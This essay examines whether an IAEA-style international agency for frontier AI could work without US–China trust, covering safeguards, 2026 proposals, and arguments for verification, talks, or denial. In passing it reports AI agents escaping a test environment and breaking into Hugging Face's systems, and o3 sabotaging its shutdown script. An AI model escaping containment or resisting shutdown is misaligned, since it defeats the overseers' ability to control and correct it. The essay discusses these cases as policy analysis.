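# Whether an IAEA-style agency for frontier AI could work without trust between the United States and China

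## What the IAEA does and what an AI counterpart is meant to do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna, with about 180 member states. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons. Since 2023, heads of AI companies, the UN Secretary-General and a growing number of governments have proposed a similar body for frontier AI, meaning the models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The leading models come from companies in the United States and China, whose governments compete over the technology and expect little good faith from each other. Whether an agency could work between them without trust depends a good deal on which kind of agency is proposed, because advocates use the IAEA comparison for several quite different kinds.

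### How the IAEA works

The agency has had three jobs since its statute came into force in 1957, and they have fairly little to do with one another day to day. One is promotional work, which consists of training, equipment and advice. Its staff help hospitals set up radiotherapy and farm ministries sterilise insect pests with radiation, and they advise governments that want a first power reactor.

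The IAEA's safety work is mainly writing standards for reactors, radioactive sources, waste and transport. These standards bind a member state only if it adopts them in its own law or accepts the agency's help with a project. The agency's safety reviewers visit a plant only when the country's government invites them.

The IAEA uses safeguards, a system of declarations, accounts, seals, cameras and inspections, to check whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons take on a legal obligation not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

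All members meet once a year in a General Conference, but a 35-state Board of Governors holds most of the power. The outgoing Board picks 13 of its members, chiefly the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the Conference elects the other 22. Most decisions need a simple majority, and no state has a veto. The Board approves each safeguards agreement and decides whether a state has broken one. It also appoints the Director General, with the Conference's approval, to head the staff for a four-year term. The staff includes a few hundred inspectors, who are international civil servants and may not take instructions from any government. A state can still reject individual inspectors, as Iran did in September 2023 when it barred several of the most experienced ones assigned to it.

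An inspection cycle begins with a declaration, in which a state with a safeguards agreement gives the agency a list of its nuclear material and the design of each facility that holds any. Inspectors walk through each facility to check that it matches the design. The agency then divides the site into zones, called material balance areas, so that the operator can measure whatever enters or leaves each one. The operator keeps inventory records, much as a warehouse does. A national authority collects the figures and reports changes in inventory to the agency in Vienna, normally within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened.

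About once a year the operator takes inventory, and inspectors come to check the result. They compare the operator's records with the government's reports, count items, measure some of them with radiation detectors, and take small samples for the agency's laboratory outside Vienna. They also check the seals on stores and containers and review footage that the agency's own cameras recorded in the months between visits. At a power reactor the count should match exactly, because fuel assemblies are large and have serial numbers. At a plant that handles powder or liquid, the records and the measured stock always differ a little, and the inspectors have to judge whether measurement error can explain the gap. If it can't, the agency asks the government for an explanation and may inspect again.

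Bookkeeping of this kind does not cover material that a state never declared. After a secret weapons programme was discovered in Iraq in 1991, the agency drew up an Additional Protocol, which most states have since accepted. Under the protocol, states declare much more, including uranium mines and centrifuge manufacturing. Inspectors may visit more places and wipe surfaces to check for particles of uranium or plutonium. Analysts in Vienna also study satellite images and published information.

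Once a year the staff draw a conclusion about each state with an agreement in force and report it to the Board. Its wording varies with how much they could see. For a state with an Additional Protocol, they may conclude, after a long evaluation, that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For a state without one, the usual conclusion covers only the material the state declared. In both cases the staff report only that they found no sign of diversion, which is weaker than proof that none took place.

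### Proposals for an AI agency, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI popularised the nuclear comparison in May 2023 with a short post, *Governance of superintelligence*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for efforts to build AI far more capable than today's. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the computing power used to train or run models). It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They suggested tracking compute and energy use, and wanted the authority to focus on the gravest risks and let individual countries decide matters such as what a chatbot may say. The following month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but said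 that only the member states could create one.

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again proposed a body similar to the IAEA, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). By May, OpenAI's version had the United States in the lead. Around the time of Donald Trump's visit to Beijing that month, Chris Lehane, the company's vice president for global policy, proposed a network linking the US Commerce Department's centre for AI standards with other countries' AI safety agencies, with room for China. DigitalToday, a South Korean outlet that took the story from the news site Cryptopolitan, reported that Lehane cited the IAEA as an example of a higher-level body that ties national regulators together. This is a modest reading of the IAEA. Lehane wanted the US government to require tests before the most powerful models are released, and the international network would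 connect national bodies of that kind.

In July Altman proposed something more like a club, a US-led forum that would set standards, provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", and make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes the proposal from an article in the *Financial Times*. The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026) reports that on 21 September OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on global technical standards, including standards for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities without human help.

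Governments produced their own text in the same week, without an American lead. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission call on companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification (how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement) and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

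The Dutch government's version of 22 September listed 21 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India are not among them. The wording is also cautious, as the leaders undertake only to explore an institution, and "enable verification" could mean anything from resident inspectors to a shared manual.

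A day later the UN Security Council met to discuss AI at France's invitation. The Council had discussed AI before, but *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. The speakers had a recent example from July, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the closed environment of an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

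The Council heard Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Altman recalled times when "countries who compete and don't always like each other very much" had come together over a powerful new technology (Reuters, in BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explicitly drew the atomic parallel (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). At the same meeting the White House science adviser rejected any new global governance structure, and China's ambassador warned against technological blocs.

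The latest text is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. France signed this one, as did Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification among the areas that need immediate results. The list in the Prime Minister of Canada's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), is the same but leaves out verification. The difference may be only a drafting slip, but it matters because verification is what separates an agency with inspectors from a forum for good practice.

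### What the agency would do

The requests cover three functions: risk evaluation, monitoring of powerful models, and common standards. Risk evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour and judging whether the precautions around it are adequate. All the requests include it, but they differ on who should judge and when. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio proposed requiring developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. The leaders' call places the test later, before release.

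*Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman told the Council no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable. No evaluator could certify that the risk is zero. In *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports a more workable standard from Altman, that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Amodei wanted evaluation systems that would let states assess for themselves what frontier models can do.

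The IAEA has no close equivalent of this function. Physicists had established that plutonium is dangerous before the agency existed, so its inspectors have to find out where the plutonium is and how much of it there is. An AI agency would also have to determine whether each model is dangerous, using tests that are still changing. The signatories of the Paris Call acknowledge this by committing to evaluation methods that keep pace with the models. They also agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format so that people in different countries can compare them.

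Monitoring is the function most like safeguards, and the proposals differ more here. OpenAI's 2023 plan was the most intrusive, with inspections and audits of any project above the threshold. In September 2026 Amodei asked for systems to verify commitments, which implies some way of looking inside another country's AI projects, or at least at the traces they leave. Most of the other requests concern incidents. Altman asked for fast and accurate reporting and classification, with secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to warn one another of new weaknesses. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Delangue went further and suggested requiring companies to share their agents' full traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Xinhua lists all of these.

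Incident reporting is far easier to agree on than inspection, but it does less because it relies on whoever had the accident to disclose it. The July break-in was in one respect a favourable case, since the agents left traces on another company's systems that the victim could count. If they had done something equally alarming inside OpenAI's own test environment, no outsider would have had a log to read. A reporting system between the United States and China would be useful for accidents that both sides want to contain, but of little use against a government that wanted to hide a project.

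The demand for common standards is the least contentious of the three and has the widest support. Altman asked for shared ways to measure capabilities and assess risks, and Amodei asked for global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. ABC News reported that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council his government would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. The Paris Call proposes building on an existing network of government evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

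The closest model at the IAEA for this work is its safety side, where states write standards together and then mostly decide for themselves whether and how to apply them. A body of this type needs members who find the standards useful, but it does not need inspectors, and it can function even if two of its members deeply distrust each other. Lehane's network of national institutes would probably be a body of this type too, despite the reference to the IAEA, unless its members gave it the power to inspect one another's laboratories.

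Some requests fall outside all three functions. Bengio wants governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines and aircraft, and to make developers carry liability insurance. Both are jobs for national law, at least at first. Amodei asked the Council to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). An agency could check compliance with such a ban, but states could adopt it before any agency existed. Delangue alone disagreed about what the danger is, worrying instead about the gap between the few companies and countries that have powerful AI and everyone else, and proposed more open-source AI as the remedy. An agency that restricted access to the strongest models could widen that gap.

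### Three meanings of trust

Several of these texts use the word "trust", but not always in the same sense. Bengio told the Council that trust within it was "fragile". He seems to mean that its members do not expect one another to keep an agreement that nobody can check. The Paris Call uses the word for confidence that results from checks, asking for "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" to foster "the necessary trust". The leaders' call asks that countries in every region have access to "trusted evaluation", which means people must believe that whoever runs the tests is competent and is not working for one side.

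Here, "trust" means the expectation that a rival will comply without checks, "confidence" means a belief in its compliance that checks have produced, and "neutrality" applies to the agency itself. Safeguards exist so that a government can be confident that a rival has kept a particular promise without trusting it in anything else. That confidence extends only as far as the checks do. If inspectors can count the chips in a data centre but cannot tell what the chips are computing, a government that relies on them can be confident about the number of chips, but it must either trust the other side about the computing or accept the risk.

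Neutrality is a separate difficulty that better instruments do not remove, because somebody has to read them and report what they show. The IAEA has faced this problem despite its international staff. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after Iranian officials accused its Director General of bias. An American-led AI agency would start with a worse problem. Altman may well be sincere in promising impartial analysis, but Chinese officials would have to trust the impartiality of a forum whose leading member is their main competitor and whose expertise might come mostly from that competitor's companies. American officials would face the same difficulty with an agency based and staffed in China. A plan that requires no trust between the two governments can therefore still fail if one of them does not trust the agency.

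### Checking other countries and checking each other

The comparison with the IAEA also conflates two jobs. One is non-proliferation, in which an agency checks third countries to make sure a dangerous capability does not spread to them. The other is arms control, in which it checks that the leading powers keep to the limits they have accepted on their own programmes.

The IAEA mainly checks states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, such as Japan, Brazil and Germany, and applies its full safeguards to them. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) made no such promise. Each has a "voluntary offer" agreement, under which it lists some civilian facilities and the agency selects a few of them for inspection. The American offer excludes whatever has direct significance for national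 security. A nuclear power can also withdraw material from the arrangement. The agency's yearly conclusion about a nuclear power covers only the material under safeguards in the selected facilities, so neither Beijing nor Washington can learn the size of the other's arsenal from it.

If an AI agency copied this coverage, its inspectors would spend most of their time in countries that have no frontier models. That could still be worthwhile, because Washington and Beijing might both want to keep other states and armed groups from acquiring a model able to help design a biological weapon, and neither would need to trust the other to want this. But the agency could not compel access to the American companies whose agents broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026, just as the IAEA cannot compel access to American weapons laboratories.

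The proposals differ on which job they intend, and mostly don't say. OpenAI's 2023 formula covered any project above a threshold, so it would affect the leading powers first, because their companies would be the first to cross it. Amodei's request that states be able to verify commitments makes most sense between powers that have commitments to make. Altman's forum of July 2026 offers the technology to those who follow the rules, which is close to the bargain that the nuclear powers made with other countries, and it suits countries that would otherwise go without. It has less to offer China, which has its own frontier industry, though access can matter there too. Chinese developers and officials had no early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that found thousands of critical software flaws, and DigitalToday relayed a warning from the research firm IDC China that this could leave a generational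 gap in cyber defence.

The institution proposed in the leaders' call would convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. If current trends hold, that model would be American or Chinese, so the members would be discussing the conduct of the US or Chinese government, neither of which signed the call. Their options would then depend on whether Washington and Beijing had given the agency access. The IAEA's record offers limited help in judging whether they would grant it, because that record comes mainly from states that had renounced nuclear weapons. The treaties that Washington and Moscow negotiated directly with each other are closer precedents for limits that two armed rivals accept on themselves, and the IAEA did not carry out the inspections under those treaties.

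## Three answers to whether such an agency needs trust

Hardly anyone who writes about an AI agency expects Washington and Beijing to trust each other soon, but people draw three conclusions from this. Some hold that good enough checks would make trust unnecessary. Others think the two governments first have to reach a working political understanding through talks, and that inspectors come late in the process. A third group expects an agency to fail, or to leave the more honest side worse off, and would rather the United States did not try. Most of the texts date from the summer and autumn of 2026, around Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September. Shortly before the visit, Forlini wrote in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) that neither Xi nor Donald Trump seemed interested in slowing AI down.

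### Checks in place of trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman begins with incentives. If American companies slow down because their safety work has fallen behind, and Chinese companies carry on at full speed, the United States may lose its advantage in the most important technology of the century. Chinese officials would fear the same loss if they suspected secret American work. Each government therefore has reason to hold back only if it is confident that the other is doing so too.

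Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School who once chaired Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, does not expect the two governments to agree soon on privacy, censorship, surveillance or military uses of AI. She thinks they need to agree only on preventing catastrophe. Neither would gain from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, speed up the design of their successors, evade oversight or help someone cause mass harm with a pathogen or a cyberattack.

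Under her pact, the two governments would agree in advance on a list of warning signs, and on which steps in development must slow or stop when the signs appear. Her examples include a rapid rise in how much AI research AI does by itself, cleverer attempts by models to manipulate their tests, a sharp advance towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, an unusual jump in the use of computing power, and practices that leave people less able to see what the systems are doing. The restrictions would take effect before a model had the dangerous ability. Until the signs appeared, the pact would place little burden on its members, which could make it easier to sign than a permanent limit on the speed of development.

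Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible. She wants detection to be likely enough, and the penalty severe enough, that a calculating government would comply. A simple calculation shows why imperfect checks might be enough. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats undetected, but loses that gain and suffers a penalty C if it is caught. If the chance of detection is p, cheating loses on average whenever p × C is larger than (1 − p) × G. The penalty therefore has to exceed the gain if the chance of detection is one in two, and nine times the gain if it is one in ten.

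Wagman takes her model of how rivals can cooperate from the international campaign against money laundering, where she worked for years. In an article that May, Wagman (2026) had already asked governments to bring in people experienced in coordinating parties that do not trust each other, alongside engineers who know how AI systems fail.

Some of the tools for reading the warning signs could come from the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a few days before Wagman's September article. Amodei argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. He writes that the beginnings of recursive self-improvement have made AI advance much faster since about the summer. The July break-in at Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet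 with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Some bank regulators already place supervisors among a bank's own staff in this way.
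2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with their governments' help where the law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", and take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

Amodei calls the embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to admitting them and had begun working with some by November. Amodei's steps do not include an agency, though an agency would need the kind of evidence these evaluators could collect. Wagman points out that evaluators can establish what happens inside a lab that admits them, but the United States would still need to find out whether China was complying, and China would need to find out whether some American lab had carried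 on in secret.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei restates the last step as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", the American rules that keep the most advanced chips out of China. He rejects a halt to development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The idea of replacing trust with checks also has supporters in Beijing. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy advises against demanding political trust first. Dong wants scientists to build technical means that make trust less necessary. Chinese, American and other researchers could work out together which abilities need testing, what evidence a developer should produce before release, and how outsiders can check a model without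 seeing its weights (the learned numbers that make it up) or its maker's trade secrets. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* also calls for verification that can work "during periods of rivalry and low trust". It faults Amodei for putting too much weight on the democracies, and proposes that a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations, have the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems.

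Neither of those texts contains a blueprint. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, supplies one, in which the agency acquires its powers one at a time. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, starts with national law. Each government requires its companies to report training runs above a threshold of compute, which in the rules of the time was 10^26 operations. Later it adds risk assessments, data-centre audits and independent tests. An International AI Agency then ties the national systems together in five phases:

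1. Government institutes run the first evaluations of frontier models.
2. The institutes develop their international network.
3. Governments work out safeguards at the AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor compliance with the safeguards.
5. The agency tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

States would face pressure to join because a companion treaty, which Belfield compares to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let them import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their national rules. The agency would also promote research and help spread the benefits of AI. Because it would grow out of cooperation among allies, its inspectors would have years of practice among friendly governments before working between hostile ones. Belfield expects the whole process to take years or decades.

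*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, collects the objections that critics of the nuclear comparison tend to repeat. Three bear directly on an agency: AI is a general-purpose technology while a bomb is a weapon, software is hard to detect, and private companies do much of the research. Belfield's design contains a reply to each.

Belfield answers the complaint that AI has too many uses by saying that the rules would cover only the largest training runs, and that inspectors already do rigorous work in the chemical industry, which also has civilian and military uses. He answers the complaint about detection by pointing out that frontier training is a physical undertaking. By 2030 a single run might need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Many steps in making the chips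 have only one to three suppliers worldwide, while each type of nuclear equipment under export control has between six and 59 manufacturers. As for private companies, he argues that the same costs mean only five to ten of them would matter. He accepts that his scheme loses much of its appeal if compute stops driving progress, or if developers learn to spread a training run over many sites.

Hatz instead answers the critics that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. The comparison gives people words for describing a rivalry, helps them avoid policies that failed, and widens the range of institutions they are willing to consider. People also learn something from finding that a nuclear policy is unsuitable for AI.

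### Talks before inspectors

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Scott Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes the meeting's limited results to this mismatch. The mismatch also shows a practical reason for talking first, since governments cannot instruct inspectors until they agree on what the inspectors should look for.

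By May 2026, Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, thought a better conversation had become possible. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had described the results as similar to his company's. Singer wants the two governments to focus on how to test models for the most extreme dangers. Both countries' tests are new and mostly lack common standards. Each side could, for example, learn from the other how to organise a red team, a group that deliberately provokes a model into misbehaving so that its developer can fix the problem before release.

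He also argues that neither side should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the danger. He wants American officials to prepare with the AI companies so that they do not accidentally give away trade secrets. He rejects a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and he thinks a grand bargain to end the competition is neither realistic nor desirable. A July article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes technical exchanges of this kind as "delicate but doable". The delicacy arises because working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it, so the two sides would have to choose techniques that add far more to safety than to capability.

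Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre where Dong works, makes the political argument more directly in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao thinks the main obstacles are political, because experts from the two countries already discuss many of the technical questions in unofficial meetings. Official talks probably need "a minimum level of mutual confidence" to make progress, and in the summer of 2026 both governments were eroding that confidence.

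After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the American frontier, the US Treasury secretary floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies. China's national database of software flaws reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned Claude internally. Xiao recommends that both governments avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks. Researchers would also need places to meet, online or in third countries, where they could disagree openly without making their next trip abroad harder.

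This kind of exchange could prevent harm long before any inspections began. If an AI system raised a false alarm or damaged a foreign network by mistake, officials on the other side, short of time and information, could take the accident for an attack and retaliate. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant government agencies. These contacts could grow into a more formal crisis line. Later in September, the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel. Xiao also proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare methods of testing, incident reporting and release. Cooperation would begin with action against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI, where Xiao sees the clearest opportunity. According to Xiao, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the July break-in, a small example of cross-border assistance.

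Some historical research supports this order of events. Hatz's review covers a 2024 study in which Jeffrey Ding examined American cooperation on nuclear safety with China, the Soviet Union and later Russia. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Frontier models are among the most complex technologies. Hatz also reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers share some idea of what a stable situation would look like.

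Most of the writers who favour talks do not ask for an agency. According to the news site PYMNTS, MacCarthy and Schonander think regular communication is a more realistic way to make AI safer than formal agreements or mutual concessions. They propose talks on testing, risk assessment and risk reduction, without binding commitments or joint policy decisions. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, wanted the September talks to address loss of control. It granted that this might look like "a fool's errand" between two countries that distrust each other so much, but considered the timing critical after the summer's incidents.

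Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* uses the Cold War as a precedent, when Washington and Moscow worked together to prevent accidental nuclear war because both could see that a launch by misunderstanding would be a disaster. Expectations for the summit were modest. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping slowdown unlikely but saw a possible opening for cooperation on the worst risks. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds in its headline that readers shouldn't count the two leaders out either.

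### The case against an agency

An AI model can draft a legal brief in the morning, write fraudulent emails at noon and help to design a protein in the evening, and an inspector who visited the data centre would find nothing in the inventory that had changed. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, use this example to argue that AI is the wrong kind of thing for a treaty. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. (Their closing note discloses that Claude drafted most of the section containing this argument, from ideas that came up in a conversation with one of them.)

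Weapons treaties work by counting items and capping their number. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the things that matter in AI are computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and none of them is suited to inspections or caps. Companies also keep their models secret, which makes the problem worse.

Their second argument is that American companies would mostly comply with a treaty because American courts and agencies would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not comply. As precedents, Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other parties knew about and left unpunished, and the Soviet Union's record of compliance, which they call extremely poor. A country that cheats gains knowledge as well as weapons, because it keeps studying the technology that the honest side has stopped working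 on. They think China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, and also because it is behind in models and hardware and would benefit if everyone else slowed down.

An agency might even spread what its founders wanted to contain. The IAEA grew out of Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share nuclear materials and expertise for civilian use. Dodge and Hochberg point out that some of the technology it shared and the people it trained ended up in weapons programmes. They expect something similar from the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025 and has since launched in Shanghai, because they think it would help Beijing obtain technology and write the rules. Less than four months after the proposal, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign against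 about thirty targets.

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as much as they can, including chips, the machines that make them, cloud access to them, software and skilled people. They prefer this to an agency. They estimate that the advantage would be useful for five to ten years, and think strict controls could bring that close to ten. They acknowledge that present controls have serious gaps. Reuters examined more than fifty Chinese tender documents and found at least eleven organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through the cloud. Dodge and Hochberg also want the United States to develop AI as quickly as possible, because they believe a better AI is the best counter to a sophisticated one.

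Vadim Kozyulin, a chief researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, shares American hawks' doubts about inspection and thinks a counterpart to the IAEA unlikely. He told Lenta.ru, in *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), that a call for a comprehensive ban makes political sense but needs a plan for verification, and he considers verification technically almost impossible. Governments may keep the most advanced work secret. The technology also has many users, often serves both civilian and military purposes, and spreads quickly because developers can build it into many other systems. Kozyulin adds that much depends on the Pentagon, whose officers understand how hard it is to control something that changes this fast.

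In 2018 Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who later worked on emerging technologies at the Pentagon, compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which armies use in almost everything they do. Negotiators can ban a type of missile, but they would struggle to define a ban on the military use of engines, let alone verify compliance, and an agency for AI would face a similar difficulty.

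The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* adds two problems that do not arise with electricity. The first is that a system that constantly rewrites its own algorithms may become unreadable even to its operators, who could then hardly explain it to an inspector. The second is time, since governments took a long time to build verification systems for earlier technologies. Anthropic has said that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped.

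### Common ground

These writers disagree much less about the danger than about the remedy. Dodge and Hochberg, the most opposed to an agency, call it "incredibly important" to find some way of controlling the spread of the most advanced AI. They cite May 2025 tests by the research group Palisade in which, in 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script meant to shut it down. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven runs. Nobody in the debate proposes to rely on Chinese or American promises alone or expects an agreement on everything.

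The two countries' rules also overlap more than their rhetoric does. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that American and Chinese frameworks have converged on testing models for a few extreme dangers and reporting serious incidents. New York's law, for example, gives companies about 72 hours to report a serious incident, and Chinese frameworks also require rapid reports.

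American writers in all three camps want to keep the chip controls. Amodei would maintain them while talking to China, Singer would refuse to trade them for safety commitments, and Dodge and Hochberg would tighten them. Xiao counts sanctions and export controls among the causes of the mistrust. So even the American proposals most open to cooperation would keep the restrictions that the Chinese delegation went to Geneva to remove.

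### Where the answers part

The three camps disagree on at least six questions on which evidence could bear.

1. Have hostile governments accepted checks on themselves before their relations improved? Wagman's approach needs the answer to be yes, at least sometimes. If checks arrived only after a political thaw, the people who want talks first have the better reading of history. Dodge and Hochberg make a further claim that the record can test, that cheats profited and honest governments paid for it.

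2. Do small exchanges lead to larger commitments? Xiao hopes that a list of emergency contacts will grow into a permanent crisis line. But the Geneva talks of 2024 led nowhere, and more than two years passed without another official conversation on AI. What the two governments have done with their agreements of 2026 is the most direct evidence available.

3. Can outsiders detect forbidden AI work early enough to act? Belfield thinks the chips and the power supply would give it away. Kozyulin, Dodge and Hochberg think a determined government could hide it. The answer depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs and on how many chips are already beyond anyone's count. It also depends on speed, because a check that takes a year would be of little use if Amodei is right to think in terms of six to twelve months.

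4. Can an inspector find a violation without learning how the model works? Singer's list of things to withhold and Dong's concern for weights and trade secrets come from the same worry. If every useful inspection exposes secrets, an agency would need the very trust it was supposed to replace. Working demonstrations would help to settle this, as would the experience of inspectors at military sites.

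5. Would American and Chinese evaluators reach the same verdict on the same model? Wagman's brakes work only if both governments agree that a warning sign has appeared, and the side in the lead would have a strong motive to deny it. The similar results from Shanghai and San Francisco are encouraging, though the two sets of researchers had no treaty obligations riding on them.

6. What would make keeping the agreement worth more than breaking it? In the sum above, a rival that expected AI to bring lasting military superiority would put G so high that few penalties could match it. Dodge and Hochberg hold roughly this view of China. Belfield relies on access to chips, which is a strong inducement only for as long as China cannot make good enough chips itself. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any deal that would keep it permanently in second place.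 He therefore wants the United States to use the threat of throttling China's progress to win a deal that binds both sides.

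## How the IAEA was founded between hostile powers, 1946 to 1972

Governments made two attempts to bring atomic energy under international control in the dozen years after Hiroshima. The first, in 1946, failed. The second, which President Eisenhower began in 1953, led to the IAEA, but the agency inspected very little until the 1960s and gained most of its powers after 1963, once American and Soviet leaders both wanted it to have them. The two countries were rivals the whole time, so good relations can't fully explain the different results.

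### The plans of 1946

In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, advised President Truman to approach the Soviet Union directly about controlling the atomic bomb. Stimson expected Soviet distrust to grow if the Americans negotiated with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip". Truman did not follow the advice, as David Fischer recounts in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. In December the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed instead to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, where governments would negotiate a plan. Fischer is well informed but hardly detached, because he helped negotiate the IAEA's statute and worked at the agency from 1957 to 1981.

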